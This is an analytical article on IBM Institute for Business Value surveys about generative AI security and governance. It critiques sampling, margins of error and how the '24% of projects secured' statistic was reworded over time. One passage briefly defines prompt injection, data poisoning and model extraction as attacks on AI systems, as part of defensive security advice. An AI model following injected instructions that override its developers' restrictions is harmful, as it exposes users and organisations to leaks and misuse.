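# IBM Institute for Business Value surveys on generative AI security and governance

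## The 2023 survey of 200 executives

In October 2023 the IBM Institute for Business Value (IBV), a research group inside IBM that surveys business leaders, published survey results on generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content. The answers of 200 executives in the United States suggested that only 24% of their organisations' generative AI projects would include a cybersecurity component within the next six months. This became the IBV's best-known statistic on AI security, though it is mostly repeated in other words. IBM's *Enterprises' best bet for the future* (2024) states that less than 25% of current projects are "being secured". Amazon Web Services (AWS), IBM's partner in that later report, advertised *Securing Generative AI*, a conversation about the research, with the claim that 76% are not. The original figure is a forecast about one component of a project,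 which is weaker evidence than a count of unprotected systems. Its reliability depends on whom the IBV asked and what those people were in a position to know.

IBM describes the IBV as its "thought leadership think tank". For about twenty years the group has surveyed and interviewed thousands of executives, consumers and outside experts a year and turned their answers into reports for managers. IBM sells AI software, security products and consulting, and it uses the IBV's numbers to sell them. IBM's *Cybersecurity in the era of generative AI* (2023), a brochure for heads of security, opens with two IBV percentages and ends with an invitation to talk to an IBM representative. IBM's blog post introducing its framework for securing generative AI relies on one of those percentages. This doesn't make the answers false, but it gives IBM a reason to ask about worries that its products address and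 to present the most alarming answers most prominently.

The IBV ran the survey with Oxford Economics, a commercial forecasting and research firm. The IBV does not say in its methodology notes which of the two wrote the questions and which found the respondents.

The IBV's work on this subject covers two activities with confusingly similar names. *Securing AI* means protecting an AI system. In IBM's brochure, that includes the training data, which attackers might steal or tamper with, the model, the infrastructure it runs on, and its use, where someone may enter a prompt designed to make it leak secrets. *AI for security* means using AI to defend computer systems, for instance by summarising incidents or searching for traces of an intruder. *Security of and by Generative AI platforms* (Hayagreevan and Khamaru, 2024), a white paper from IBM's consulting arm, makes this distinction in its title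 and treats the two under separate headings. *AI governance* is broader than either and consists of the policies, roles and checks by which an organisation decides how its people may build and use AI.

### Who answered

The 24% comes from a pulse survey, a short questionnaire on one subject that researchers can run within weeks. The IBV ran ten of them on generative AI in 2023, each with 110 to 414 respondents. Its book *The CEO's Guide to Generative AI* (2024) lists them all at the back. The IBV gave its fullest description of the security survey only in May 2024, in the report *Securing generative AI*.

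All 200 respondents worked in the United States, either for US organisations or for multinationals with a significant US presence. They included chief executives (CEOs), chief information security officers (CISOs), chief information officers (CIOs) and chief data officers. They came from 17 industries, including consumer banking, oil and gas, and federal and state government, with an average of about twelve respondents each.

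To take part, executives had to be moderately or very familiar with generative AI and work at an organisation that was piloting or implementing it. They also needed firsthand knowledge of the organisation's security spending, either because they were "aware and consistently involved" or because they worked on projects and influenced investments.

The screening suits the IBV's purpose, since there is little point in asking about the security of projects that do not exist. But it excludes organisations that were still only considering generative AI and those that had forbidden it, perhaps because of the security risk. The sample therefore lacks the most cautious employers, which may raise the share of respondents who put innovation first. It also lacks executives with no role in security spending, which may lower that share, because people who help set a security budget have reason to call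 security important. The survey did not include the engineers and security staff who would know at first hand whether a given project had any protection. A CEO who answers that question is usually repeating what someone else reported, or guessing. The IBV does not say how many of the 200 were CEOs, how many were CISOs, or how large their employers were.

*Securing generative AI* dates the fieldwork to the third quarter of 2023, which ended on 30 September, while the book dates it to September and October. The results came out on 10 October, so any October fieldwork cannot have lasted long, and the difference hardly affects how to read the answers. There are similar inconsistencies elsewhere in the series. For example, the October 2023 guides date a compliance survey to August and September, while the book dates it to September alone.

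### What they said

The results first appeared in *The CEO's guide to generative AI: Cybersecurity*, part seven of a series of short guides for chief executives, which IBM also published in German as *Der CEO-Leitfaden zur generativen KI* (2023). Of the executives, 94% considered it important to secure AI solutions before deployment, but 69% said that innovation takes precedence over cybersecurity for generative AI. Nearly half (47%) feared that adopting generative AI in their operations would lead to new kinds of attack on their AI models, data or services, and 84% planned to prioritise generative AI cybersecurity products over conventional ones.

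The 84% figure concerns AI for security, and the IBV discusses it under the benefits of using generative AI as a defensive tool. The figure does not measure whether the same executives protect the AI they already run. A company can buy an AI product that sorts security alerts and leave its own customer chatbot unprotected.

The executives reported that their 2023 "AI cybersecurity budgets" were 51% higher than in 2021, and they expected a further 43% rise by 2025. Together, these increases amount to the 116% (1.51 × 1.43 ≈ 2.16) that McCurdy (2023) reported when announcing the guide on an IBM blog. The IBV does not define "AI cybersecurity budgets", so the money might be for securing AI, for using AI in security, or for both. The 2021 baseline is also low for anything related to generative AI, because ChatGPT was not released until late 2022.

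According to the guide, 24% of the executives' generative AI projects "will include a cybersecurity component within the next six months", a prediction that runs to about March or April 2024. It is not quite clear whether the figure includes projects that already had such a component in the autumn of 2023 or only those about to get one. The IBV also does not define "component", which could mean anything from a password policy to a full programme of attack testing. An executive might or might not have counted a project that relied entirely on an outside AI provider's protections, depending on how they understood the question.

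### Figures from other surveys

The guide mixes results from several surveys. Its closing note lists the sizes and dates of four of them but does not match them to the individual percentages. The endnotes of the IBV's book do, so readers can tell which survey produced each of the figures that people most often quote together.

| Finding | Survey | Respondents | Fieldwork, as dated in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
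| 94% call securing AI before deployment important; 69% put innovation first; 47% fear new attacks on their AI; 84% favour generative AI security products; 24% of projects will include a security component | Security | 200 US executives | September–October 2023 |
| 96% say adopting generative AI makes a breach likely within three years; 69% expect a regulatory fine; fewer than 60% feel prepared for AI regulation | Integrity and compliance | 200 US executives | September 2023 |
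| 72% say their organisations will forgo benefits of generative AI over ethical concerns | Impact on labour | 300 US executives | May–June 2023 |
| 84% worry about widespread or catastrophic cyberattacks | Impact on hybrid cloud | 414 US executives | May–June 2023 |

The hardest figure to interpret is the 96% of executives who thought a breach likely. The IBV asked about breaches in its compliance survey and about innovation in its security survey, so nobody can tell from the published figures how many executives both expected a breach and put innovation first. McCurdy introduces the guide as drawing on 200 C-suite leaders and reports that 69% of them put innovation first "even though 96%" think a breach likely, so readers will naturally picture one group that expects to be hacked and presses on regardless. The 96% also lacks a comparison. Large organisations suffer breaches without generative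 AI, and the IBV doesn't report how many executives would have expected one anyway.

The figures on fines and readiness come from the companion guide, *The CEO's guide to generative AI: Responsible AI & ethics* (2023). The IBV introduces them with the word "Globally", although every respondent was in the United States. The 69% who expect a fine and the 69% who put innovation first are unrelated findings. At the time, the IBV described the European Union's AI Act as "imminent", so some of these executives were presumably predicting fines under rules that lawmakers had not finished writing.

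The ethics guide gives two versions of the result on forgone benefits. According to the running text, 72% of organisations will forgo them; according to the large print beside it, 72% of executives say their organisations will. Only the second version describes what the survey measured, and the IBV used that version in the book. The finding just above it, that 56% of CEOs were delaying major investments until they had clarity on AI rules, comes from a separate IBV study of 3,000 CEOs around the world in 2023. The guide's short paragraph on regulation therefore presents findings from three different groups of people as if they came from one.

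### Important, but second

Of the 200 executives, 94% (188) called it important to secure AI before deployment, and 69% (138) put innovation first. Even if all 12 executives outside the first group put innovation first, the other 126 who did so must have given both answers. Between 63% and 69% of the sample therefore held both views. This assumes that everyone answered both questions, and rounding in the published percentages could lower the minimum by a point.

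The IBV sees a "glaring disconnect" between what executives understand about security and what they do about it. McCurdy goes further, saying that business leaders are apparently developing new capabilities "without addressing new security risks". The two answers alone don't support that, because a respondent can rate several things "important" and still say that one of them "takes precedence".

The words "before deployment" make the answers harder to reconcile. If a company should secure its AI before releasing it, putting innovation first would presumably mean sometimes releasing AI unsecured. The IBV does not report how often that happened or how long a delay the executives would have accepted for the sake of security. In the published answers, the executives seem to rank security second to innovation without contradicting themselves. The argument that companies don't act on what their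 executives say rests on the 24% figure, which is a forecast.

### How precise the percentages are

Suppose that the 200 were a random sample of all the executives who met the IBV's criteria. The usual 95% margin of error for the 69% would then be

1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 200) ≈ 0.064,

or about 6 points either way, so that the true share would plausibly lie between 63% and 75%. For the 94% the margin would be about 3 points. Within a single industry, with some twelve respondents, it would be around 26 points, too wide to tell banks from retailers.

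The sample may well not have been random. In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, but research firms more often recruit executives from panels, which are lists of people who have agreed to take surveys. These people may be more interested in the subject than colleagues who ignore the invitation, or have more time. The IBV does not say how the 200 were recruited, how many others declined, or how many failed the screening. If the recruitment favoured AI enthusiasts, a larger survey recruited in the same way would have had the same bias despite its smaller margin of error. The 6-point margin is therefore best taken as a minimum for the uncertainty.

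Even this calculation is not possible for the 24%, because that figure is a share of projects, not of the 200 executives. Presumably each executive estimated a percentage for the organisation's own projects and the IBV averaged the estimates, though it does not describe this step. The margin of error for an average depends on how widely the answers vary. If most executives gave answers between 15% and 35%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin would be about 1.4 points. If 48 executives said "all our projects" and 152 said "none", the average would still be 24%, but the margin would be about 6 points, and the finding would mean that a minority of organisations were careful while the majority did nothing.

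The margin of error is at most six points for a plain average of 200 answers between 0 and 100%, assuming a random sample. If the IBV weighted the answers by the number of projects each organisation had, a few very large companies could dominate the result, and the margin could exceed six points.

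## The May 2024 report and its 24% figure

On 6 May 2024, IBM and AWS published *Securing generative AI: What matters now*, which IBM's later sales material cites as the source of the 24% figure. Two of its five authors work for AWS, two for IBM's security and consulting businesses, and one for the IBV. They attribute the figure to "a recent study of C-suite executives".

That study is almost certainly the survey whose results the IBV had published the previous October, though the IBV doesn't say so. The number of respondents, the country, the partner and the number of industries in the methodology note all match, but they also match the IBV's compliance survey from the same period. The subject and the results are better evidence. The May report gives 24% for secured projects, "nearly 70%" for executives who put innovation first, and 47% for those who feared new attacks on their AI. In its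 book, the IBV credits all three figures to the security survey, and a second group of 200 people would be unlikely to reproduce them.

IBM announced the report as "introducing new data". The IBV had not published several of the answers before, but the 24% figure was already nearly seven months old.

### From "will include" to "are being secured"

The IBV has published four versions of the figure, most recently on 6 January 2025 in the second edition of *The CEO's Guide to Generative AI* (IBM, 2025).

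| Where | How the IBV describes the 24% | What that would mean, taken literally |
|---|---|---|
| IBV guide, October 2023 | Projects that "will include a cybersecurity component within the next six months" | A forecast for spring 2024 |
| IBV report, May 2024, main text | "Current" projects that "have a component to secure the initiatives" | A count, in spring 2024, of projects with at least one protective measure |
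| IBV report, May 2024, key takeaways | "Current" projects that "are being secured" | A count, in spring 2024, of projects under active protection |
| IBV book, second edition, January 2025 | "Early" projects that "included a cybersecurity component" | A look back at what companies had already done |

The six-month forecast period had just ended by May 2024. The word "current" therefore presents the executives' expectation as a fact about a date when no one had surveyed them, and it would be accurate only if the forecast had proved exactly right. "Early" at least indicates that the projects are old, but "included" presents as fact what executives, according to the 2023 wording, only expected.

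Perhaps the 2023 wording was the imprecise one, and the IBV had asked about existing projects all along. The text of the question would settle this, but the IBV doesn't give it in the guide, the report or either edition of the book, though it prints the questions behind several of the May report's charts.

The change from having a security component to "being secured" matters as much as the change of tense. A chatbot with a login page has a security component, but a customer who logs in may still get it to reveal someone else's records. Access controls that protect everything on the company's network may also cover a project that has no security component.

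In a podcast of 18 June 2024, AWS reversed the figure, saying that 76% of projects "aren't being secured". That is true only if every project without a security component has no protection at all. On its web page for the report, AWS calls security "a weak point" in 76% of initiatives. This describes the quality of the protection, whereas every version of the IBV's main wording concerns only whether a security component exists.

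Journalists mostly repeated the May wording. VentureBeat's *What will it take to secure generative AI?* reported that organisations were securing 24% of their current projects. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSAC*, a report from the RSA security conference, said in its headline that "70% of Businesses" put innovation first, though the survey covered only US executives whose organisations were already piloting or using generative AI. UNESA's *IBM's research reveals how security is often overlooked in GenAI projects*, on an Indonesian university's website, applied the figure to executives instead of projects, saying that only 24% of executives had built security into their projects.

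A share of projects can't be converted into a share of companies or executives. Suppose five companies run 25 projects between them, and 6 of the 25, or 24%, have a security component. If all 6 belong to one company, only 20% of the companies have "integrated security" into any project. But if each company runs five projects, and four companies secure one project each while the fifth secures two, then 100% of the companies have done so, though none has secured all its projects.

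IBM was still using the figure to sell products in 2025. Its brochure for Guardium AI Security, a program that finds and monitors a company's AI systems, states that 24% of "current" projects are being secured and calls the remainder a "staggering gap". The brochure says the gap is widened further by shadow AI (tools that employees use without the security team's knowledge) and AI agents (which carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction). IBM gives no figure for either. In a book for chief executives that same year, IBM described the same projects as "early".

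### What else the executives answered

Of the 200 executives, 82% called secure and trustworthy AI essential to the success of their business. Because the question combined security with trustworthiness, respondents could agree even if they worried mainly about chatbots inventing facts rather than about hackers. According to IBM's announcement, 81% thought generative AI needs a fundamentally new security governance model. However, Akiba Saeedi, IBM's vice president for data security, told Infosecurity Magazine that most mature organisations already have a framework they can build on.

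The IBV also asked what concerned executives most about adopting generative AI. The most common answer was business disruption (56%), followed by a loss of creative thinking (52%), unpredictable risks and new vulnerabilities (51%), trouble finding skilled staff (48%), new attacks on their AI (47%) and uncertainty about where and how much to invest (47%). IBM and AWS conclude that "a majority" worry about unpredictable risks and yet do not prioritise security. That majority is about 102 of 200 respondents, with a margin of error of about 7 points. About as many worried about a loss of creative thinking, so the answers look to me more like general unease about the technology than a specific fear of attack.

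Fewer than 20% of respondents were concerned about liability for wrong outputs. IBM and AWS treat this as complacency and cite another IBV survey of 2,000 executives who manage suppliers, only 30% of whom said they validate the integrity of generative AI outputs. The share concerned about liability is surprisingly low next to the 69% who expected a regulatory fine in the compliance survey, but the two results are compatible because regulators can fine a company for mishandling personal data even if its AI never gives a wrong answer. The results also come from different questionnaires and probably different people.

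IBM and AWS describe some of the report's borrowed figures carelessly. To show that many companies lack basic security, they write that "most respondents" in a survey of more than 2,300 executives were still piloting three general security practices, but the percentages they give are 34%, 42% and 43%, all less than half.

### Who supplies the "gen AI security"

One of the report's key takeaways is the claim that outside suppliers meet more than 90% of organisations' "gen AI security requirements". The figure comes from the question "How are you enabling generative AI for security capabilities?", which is about using AI for security. It therefore does not show who protects companies' own AI, or whether anyone does, although a reader would take it to mean that outsiders protect nearly all of it.

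The answers were a security product (31%), a managed services provider (21%), an ecosystem partner or other supplier (20%), a cloud provider such as AWS (20%) and an internally developed solution (9%). The four outside sources add up to 92%, but IBM and AWS are inconsistent about what this is a percentage of. The report's chart presents it as a share of security capabilities, the key takeaway as a share of requirements, and IBM's announcement as a share of surveyed organisations. The answers add up to 100% apart from rounding, so each executive either chose one source or divided the company's capabilities among all five. The announcement's description would be correct only in the first case.

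The announcement's claim that 76% of organisations "seek a partner" to help them build a cost case has a similar weakness. The IBV had asked how important various qualities were "when choosing a partner", so an executive with no intention of hiring anyone could still rate the cost case important. In a later survey of 1,000 executives, conducted with the security company Palo Alto Networks, the IBV treated securing AI and using AI for security as separate subjects.

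### The threats and the layers of protection

The report's practical half depends much less on the survey. IBM and AWS sort threats into three classes. Conventional ones, such as malware, need the same care as before. Other familiar threats become more dangerous when attackers use AI: IBM's security teams found that generative AI cut the time needed to write an effective phishing email by 99.5%, which would turn an eight-hour job into one of under two and a half minutes. Both of these affect companies that have no AI at all. The remaining class consists of attacks on AI systems themselves, and these are the ones that call for new defences:

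- In *prompt injection*, an attacker writes input that makes a model ignore its developers' restrictions and do something they did not intend.
- In *data poisoning*, an attacker alters the data used to train a model in order to change how it behaves.
- In *model extraction*, an attacker copies a model's behaviour by studying how its outputs respond to inputs.

In 2024, IBM and AWS said such techniques were not yet common but were likely to spread. They expected attackers to start with whatever has the greatest effect for the least effort. They advised companies to focus first on theft of sensitive data and supply chain exploits, in which someone plants a harmful model or attacks the systems connected to one.

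The defence begins with governance, risk and compliance (GRC), the corporate function that sets rules, tracks risks and checks that the company obeys the law. IBM puts this first because nobody can recognise a deviation without knowing how the system should behave. If a bank has never decided whether its chatbot may discuss account balances, its security team cannot tell whether a conversation about balances is legitimate or a leak. Once the rules exist, the company secures the data it collects, the model's development and training, the model in live use, the surrounding applications and the underlying infrastructure. IBM had already set out a similar approach in its framework for securing generative AI. IBM's *Generative AI security requires a solid framework* gives more specific advice on live use, saying that the company should watch for prompt injections and for outputs that contain sensitive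 data, and be able to deny access to a compromised model or disconnect it.

How much of the security a company is responsible for depends on how it obtains its AI. The report adapts a principle from cloud computing, where the provider and the customer are each responsible for part of the security.

| What the company does | What the provider secures | What the company secures |
|---|---|---|
| Buys an application, such as ChatGPT or office software with AI features | Training data, model and infrastructure | What employees type in, who may use the tool, and whether the provider may keep the data |
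| Builds on a platform with ready-trained models | Part of the infrastructure | Its own training data, the model as adapted and used, and connections to other software |
| Trains its own model | Little, apart from any rented computing capacity | Nearly everything, including the software libraries on which the model depends |

When a company buys AI applications, the main danger is that its own staff may paste confidential material into a tool the security team doesn't know about. To show the scale of shadow AI, IBM and AWS cite a finding that 41% of employees had acquired, modified or created technology without the IT department's knowledge. The figure comes from a March 2023 Gartner press release and covers technology in general, not just AI.

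The division of responsibility also affects how to interpret the 24%. A project without its own security component may be a purchased application that its provider protects, or an in-house model that is badly exposed. The IBV does not break the figure down by type of project.

The report closes with an action guide under four headings: assess, implement, monitor and educate. The guide recommends that a company first find out where it already uses AI, through which providers and for which users, and then look for gaps. It also recommends setting up governance jointly with the business, risk, data and security teams, and managing the risks of third-party models and data. The later steps are regular audits, tests in which specialists attack the system, and training for everyone who builds or uses it. The order is sensible, but the guide gives no costs and does not identify steps that a company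 with little money could skip.

### Whether early security speeds up innovation

IBM and AWS argue that building in security from the start can speed up innovation, and that companies don't have to choose between the two. Their main precedent is the move to the cloud, which companies made in a hurry, often without adequate controls. According to Saeedi, misconfigured cloud systems are now among the most common ways in for attackers. Dimple Ahluwalia of IBM Consulting, who co-wrote the report, told VentureBeat that the same was happening with generative AI. On this view, companies that skip the controls have to do the work later, on systems that customers already rely on.

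Late repairs may be especially expensive with AI. If a company trains a model on records that it should have excluded or that an attacker has altered, deleting the records does not remove their effect on the model, so the company may have to retrain it. Early rules also help later projects, because teams can start work without renegotiating which data they may use and who must approve their plans. Regulators and customers will eventually ask about such rules too. IBM's researchers expected attackers to target AI more broadly once the market had settled on common technologies, so companies still running pilots in 2024 had time to prepare. I find this a good argument, particularly for companies that train or adapt models on their own data.

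The survey gives almost no support to the claim that securing AI projects early pays off. The IBV does not report whether companies that did so launched their projects sooner. The closest the report comes to a measured benefit is a finding from a 2022 IBV study that leading adopters of AI in security cut the time to detect incidents by a third and the cost of data breaches by at least 18%. That finding concerns using AI for security rather than securing AI. The report's one customer story is about EVERSANA, a services company for drug makers that builds on AWS's platform. EVERSANA expects automation to shorten some approvals from weeks to days. Only later studies provided evidence on whether controls on AI pay off.

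Both sponsors also sell the kinds of products and services that the report promotes. The report opens with a page on how IBM and AWS can help, and its action guide recommends attack testing. IBM launched a service that does this testing on AI systems the day the report came out, according to VentureBeat. AWS sells access to pre-trained models through the kind of platform the report praises for having some security "baked in". This is a reason to check the advice, but much of it would be sound whoever gave it, and a company can list its AI tools or write a policy on confidential data without buying anything. I would worry more about the numbers. The wording changed from "will include" to "are being secured", and the 90% figure came to describe something different, and both changes help to sell security services.

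The 76% also can't be read as a count of exposed systems, because the survey included organisations that were only piloting generative AI and didn't establish how many of the projects held sensitive data or were open to outsiders. A trial in which ten employees summarise public documents offers an attacker very little. IBM could reply that pilots often use real data, which can leak before a product is finished. The report cites Samsung, which banned tools such as ChatGPT after employees had misused them. Pilots also turn into products, sometimes without their shortcuts being fixed. These are good reasons to think about security during a pilot, but they don't establish how many systems were exposed.

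## The 2024 surveys on AI governance

In 2024 the IBV turned to AI governance, and two of its surveys had far larger and more international samples than the 200 executives behind the 24% figure. Most respondents agreed that AI needs governance. The share who said their own organisation had some form of it ranges from 21% to 80%, largely because the questions differ. For example, an executive may know that a risk committee exists without believing it works well.

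### Chief executives

IBM's *As CEOs Race Towards Gen AI Adoption* (2024), a press release of 16 May, reports on a survey of 3,000 CEOs from more than 30 countries and 26 industries. That number combines two rounds described in the full study, the IBV's *6 hard truths CEOs must face* (2024). Working with Oxford Economics, the IBV surveyed 2,500 CEOs between December 2023 and March 2024, then 550 in 11 countries in April. The second edition of the IBV's book cites 2,500 CEOs and fieldwork ending in February, presumably referring to the first round.

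The April round covered subjects including regulation and the adoption of generative AI, but the IBV does not say which round each percentage came from. This hardly affects the precision, since the margin of error for a result near 40% would be about 2 points with 2,500 respondents and 4 points with 550 if the samples were random. The IBV planned its sample by region and industry, and counted general managers, managing directors and public-sector leaders as CEOs.

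Three-quarters of the CEOs said that trusted AI is impossible without effective AI governance in their organisation, but only 39% said they had good governance of generative AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 36% of the sample considered governance indispensable but did not claim to have good governance. Some of them had little generative AI to govern, since 24% of organisations in the same study were not investing in it and another 47% were still experimenting. If none of the non-investors claimed good governance, 51% of the remaining CEOs did.

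Of the CEOs surveyed, 68% also agreed that companies must establish governance while they design an AI system rather than after they deploy it. According to IBM, 61% were pushing their organisations to adopt generative AI faster than some people found comfortable, and 51% said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. To keep their competitive edge, 62% would take more risk than their competitors, and 67% said the productivity gains from automation were so great that they must accept significant risk.

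These answers are weaker evidence of recklessness than they seem. Neither risk question specifies the kind of risk, and a CEO who would risk losing money on a new product might still refuse to release a chatbot that could leak customer records. The 62% also partly reflects self-image, since at most half the companies in a market can take more risk than the median company.

CEOs' views on leadership may also help explain the shortage of good governance. The IBV found that 81% of CEOs thought a common vision produces better outcomes than precise standards and targets. The question was about leading a team in general, but AI governance depends on precise standards, such as who may approve a model and which data it may use.

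The European Union's AI Act was close to adoption, and 57% of the CEOs said its guidelines increased their willingness to invest in generative AI. Because of the Act's requirements, 35% planned to accelerate their adoption in 2024, 46% to maintain their pace, 17% to slow down and 2% to stop. The IBV concludes that the Act "isn't slowing anybody down", although 19% planned to slow down or stop. In the second edition of the book, these answers replace the 2023 finding that 56% of CEOs were delaying major investments until the rules were clear. The two questions are too different to show how much attitudes had changed.

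### Technology leaders

The IBV's *6 blind spots tech leaders must reveal* draws on a survey that the institute and Oxford Economics conducted in the first quarter of 2024. The survey covered 2,500 chief technology, information and data officers from 26 industries and 34 countries. IBM (2024) announced the results on 21 August. A 2026 IBV study also covered technology leaders.

Of these executives, 65% said they had governance in place for AI workflows. The IBV also asked how far their organisations delivered on particular practices. *C-Suite Less Confident in Delivering Basic IT Services*, APMdigest's trade report on the study, gives the results as 50% for explainability (making AI decisions understandable to people), 46% for privacy, 45% for transparency and 37% for fairness.

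The IBV counted only respondents who answered "to a large extent" or "to a very large extent", so the half not counted on explainability may include companies making moderate progress. This is still the most informative of the 2024 results, because the same respondents made a general claim and then rated specific practices. At least 28% of them had governance in place but did not deliver fairness to a large extent. Some may run systems for which fairness hardly matters, such as software that inspects machine parts. That explanation is less convincing for privacy, where the gap is at least 19%.

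Only 29% of technology leaders strongly agreed that their company's data had the quality, accessibility and security needed to scale generative AI efficiently, and 45% had become more concerned about its accuracy or bias in the previous six months.

According to APMdigest, 70% of technology leaders saw regulatory change as an opportunity, compared with 50% of CEOs. One possible reason is that new rules help a technology department argue for a larger budget, while the CEO has to answer for any fine. Still, 41% of the technology leaders said their concern about regulation and compliance as a barrier to generative AI had grown over the previous six months.

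### Risk and finance chiefs

In August 2024 the IBV published a guide to risk management, which became a chapter in the second edition of its book. The chapter draws on three surveys, of 210 US executives (on risk and generative AI, May and June 2024), 5,000 executives worldwide (January to March 2024), and the 2,500 CEOs. The IBV does not say which survey each result comes from, but the answers of chief risk officers and chief financial officers presumably come from the group of 210. It also does not say how many of the 210 held those two posts. The margin of error for most results would be 6 to 7 points if all of them did, and wider if fewer did.

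In the most quoted result, 63% of risk and finance chiefs focused on regulatory and compliance risks, while only 29% said their organisations had sufficiently addressed them. "Focused" may be too strong, because elsewhere in the chapter the 63% is the share who consider compliance risk when they invest in generative AI. Privacy followed at 58%, and bias and misinformation in decision-making at 56%.

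The other answers point the same way:

- 57% expected their organisation's use of generative AI to increase its overall exposure to risk.
- 68% said they were insufficiently prepared for the risks of generative AI.
- 70% lacked the expertise to keep up with its development and continuously address new risks.
- 60% described their approach to managing these risks as ad hoc, limited to select processes or non-existent.

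The last figure combines very different companies. A company that uses generative AI only in customer service, and controls it strictly there, could truthfully choose "select processes" and be counted in the same 60% as one with no controls.

Much of the chapter concerns using generative AI to manage risk, rather than managing the risks of generative AI. Sixty-seven percent of the risk and finance chiefs said they needed to adopt generative AI for risk management quickly to keep up with competitors. But the risk function ranked 12th out of 13 business functions in adoption.

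### The October guide and its trust factors

The IBV's *The enterprise guide to AI governance*, published in October 2024, combines survey results with advice organised around three "trust factors". A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications can illustrate them.

*Accountability* means that someone is in charge. The IBV wants a senior executive to lead governance, with the authority and money to do it. It also wants outside software suppliers to be audited too. At the bank, a named executive would be responsible for the loan model.

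*Transparency* means that people can see how the organisation designed and developed the system. The bank should be able to say whether it gathered the training data with consent, whether the data represents all the communities the bank serves, how often it audits the model and how much better the model performs than a human. The IBV recommends that people from several disciplines, including law and psychology, examine these questions, because a purely technical team may overlook a bias.

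*Explainability* concerns individual results. A rejected applicant should be able to learn why the system recommended a refusal, in terms a person without technical training can follow.

Transparency and explainability rely on *data provenance*, the ability to explain and verify where data came from and what has happened to it since. For higher-risk uses, the IBV suggests that every output come with an account of the data behind it. Such an account helps an auditor find a faulty or unlawfully obtained data set, but it does not by itself show how a model weighed an applicant's income against their debts.

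The guide includes one measured benefit. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of 27 large organisations including IBM, developed a standard set of 22 fields for recording a data set's origin and the rights attached to it. IBM tested the standard in early 2024 when clearing data for training AI models. Processing time fell by 58% for third-party data and by 62% for IBM's own data. The IBV calls the standard "a meaningful contributing factor", so other changes also played a part, and IBM belongs to the group that developed the standard. Still, the test provides measured evidence that a control helped speed up work, which surveys of executives' opinions can't provide.

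### Where the guide's figures come from

The guide has no methodology note. Its footnotes trace some of the percentages to earlier IBV publications, including *The ingenuity of generative AI* and *Disruption by design*, both from June 2024. Other percentages have no source beyond "our research".

| Figure in the guide | Source | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 68% want governance set at the design stage | CEO study | CEOs worldwide |
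| 63% focus on compliance risks; 29% say these are sufficiently addressed | Risk management guide | Risk and finance chiefs, probably from the survey of 210 US executives |
| 60% are considering additional AI policies | Risk management guide | CEOs, from a survey the IBV does not identify |
| 47% have a generative AI ethics council | *Disruption by design* | C-suite leaders, creative executives and managers, and designers |
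| 77% consider generative AI ready for the market and quick adoption necessary | *The ingenuity of generative AI* | "Business leaders" |
| 21% call their governance systemic or innovative; 80% have a separate risk function | Not given | "Executives" and "C-suite executives" |
| AI ethics will take 5.4% of AI spending in 2025 | Not given | Not given |

The spending figure could plausibly have come from the survey of 5,000 executives, because the IBV also used that survey for the ethics chapter of its book. There is even less evidence of where the 21% and 80% figures came from. The guide's documentation of these figures falls short of its own advice to companies on data provenance.

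The 68% figure covers all the CEOs, regardless of how technologically mature their organisations are. It therefore doesn't show whether maturity is linked to governance, although the IBV says that mature organisations tend to prioritise governance and cites the figure as an example.

### Why 80% and 21% can both be right

According to the guide, 80% of C-suite executives have "a separate risk function dedicated to using AI or gen AI", yet only 21% of executives describe their organisation's governance as systemic or innovative. The IBV takes the 80% to mean a function that oversees AI, since it says these executives want to reduce unintended harm and bias. Read literally, the wording could also describe a risk department that uses AI as a tool, but the IBV's reading fits better with risk departments' slow adoption of generative AI.

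A company can quickly set up such a function by giving a couple of employees a title. Governance becomes systemic only when those employees know about every AI project, can stop any of them, and check each one again after release. A risk team that reviews new products but never hears about the tools the marketing department buys would count towards the 80%, but an executive answering honestly would not call the company's governance systemic. If both figures come from the same survey, at least 59% of respondents had the function but not that level of maturity.

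The 47% who had an ethics council may likewise include some whose councils meet monthly and reject projects, and others whose councils wrote a policy and never met again. The guide also reports that 78% of executives maintain robust documentation with explainability and 74% conduct ethical impact assessments. It presents these figures as evidence that executives "recognize the importance" of explainability, which is much easier than documenting it. The 78% is also hard to reconcile with the answers from technology leaders, only half of whom said they delivered explainability to a large extent.

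The gap between intention and practice existed before ChatGPT was released. In a study published in April 2022, 79% of executives considered AI ethics important to their company-wide approach, but fewer than 25% had put common ethical principles into operation. The IBV reported these figures in the first edition of its book and repeated them in the 2025 edition, in a chapter on generative AI.

### Two forecasts for ethics spending

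The IBV has published two incompatible sets of figures for spending on AI ethics. In the first edition of the book, it says that AI ethics would rise from 3% of AI spending in 2018 to nearly 9% in 2025, and credits its 2023 compliance survey. The October 2024 guide gives the share as 2.9% in 2022 and 4.6% in 2024, with a forecast of 5.4% for 2025. A company with an AI budget of $10 million would spend about $900,000 on AI ethics in 2025 under the first forecast and $540,000 under the second.

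Executives may have revised their plans as AI budgets grew. If a company kept its ethics budget at $900,000 while its AI budget rose from $10 million to $16.7 million, the share spent on ethics would fall from 9% to 5.4%. The starting figures suggest that the surveys also measured different things. If both were right, the share would have stayed at about 3% from 2018 to 2022. The IBV does not define spending on AI ethics in either publication, and few companies are likely to record it separately. One executive might include privacy lawyers' salaries, and another only the cost of an ethics course.

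In the second edition of the book, the IBV drops the 9% figure and says instead that executives expect investments in AI ethics "to double between 2022 and 2025". This roughly fits the guide, in which the share grows by a factor of 1.86, but doubling the share is different from doubling the amount. If AI budgets also doubled, a doubled share would mean four times the spending on AI ethics.

### Trust, compliance and speed

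In the CEO study, 71% said that customer trust would affect their success more than any specific product or service, and 80% called openness about their use of new technologies critical to earning that trust. But the IBV reports that CEOs felt nearly four times as much pressure from investors to accelerate the adoption of generative AI as to slow it down. These answers do not show how much delay the executives would have accepted for the sake of safety, and neither does the 2023 finding that 69% put innovation first.

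The CEOs also rated their own companies' governance. The surveys have no common definition of "good" governance, so each CEO used their own standard, and the strictest companies may have received the lowest ratings. For example, if a company listed its 40 AI systems and found that 12 had no responsible owner, its CEO might hesitate to call its governance good. The CEO of a competitor that had never made such a list could sincerely give a good rating, because the company would not have found the problem.

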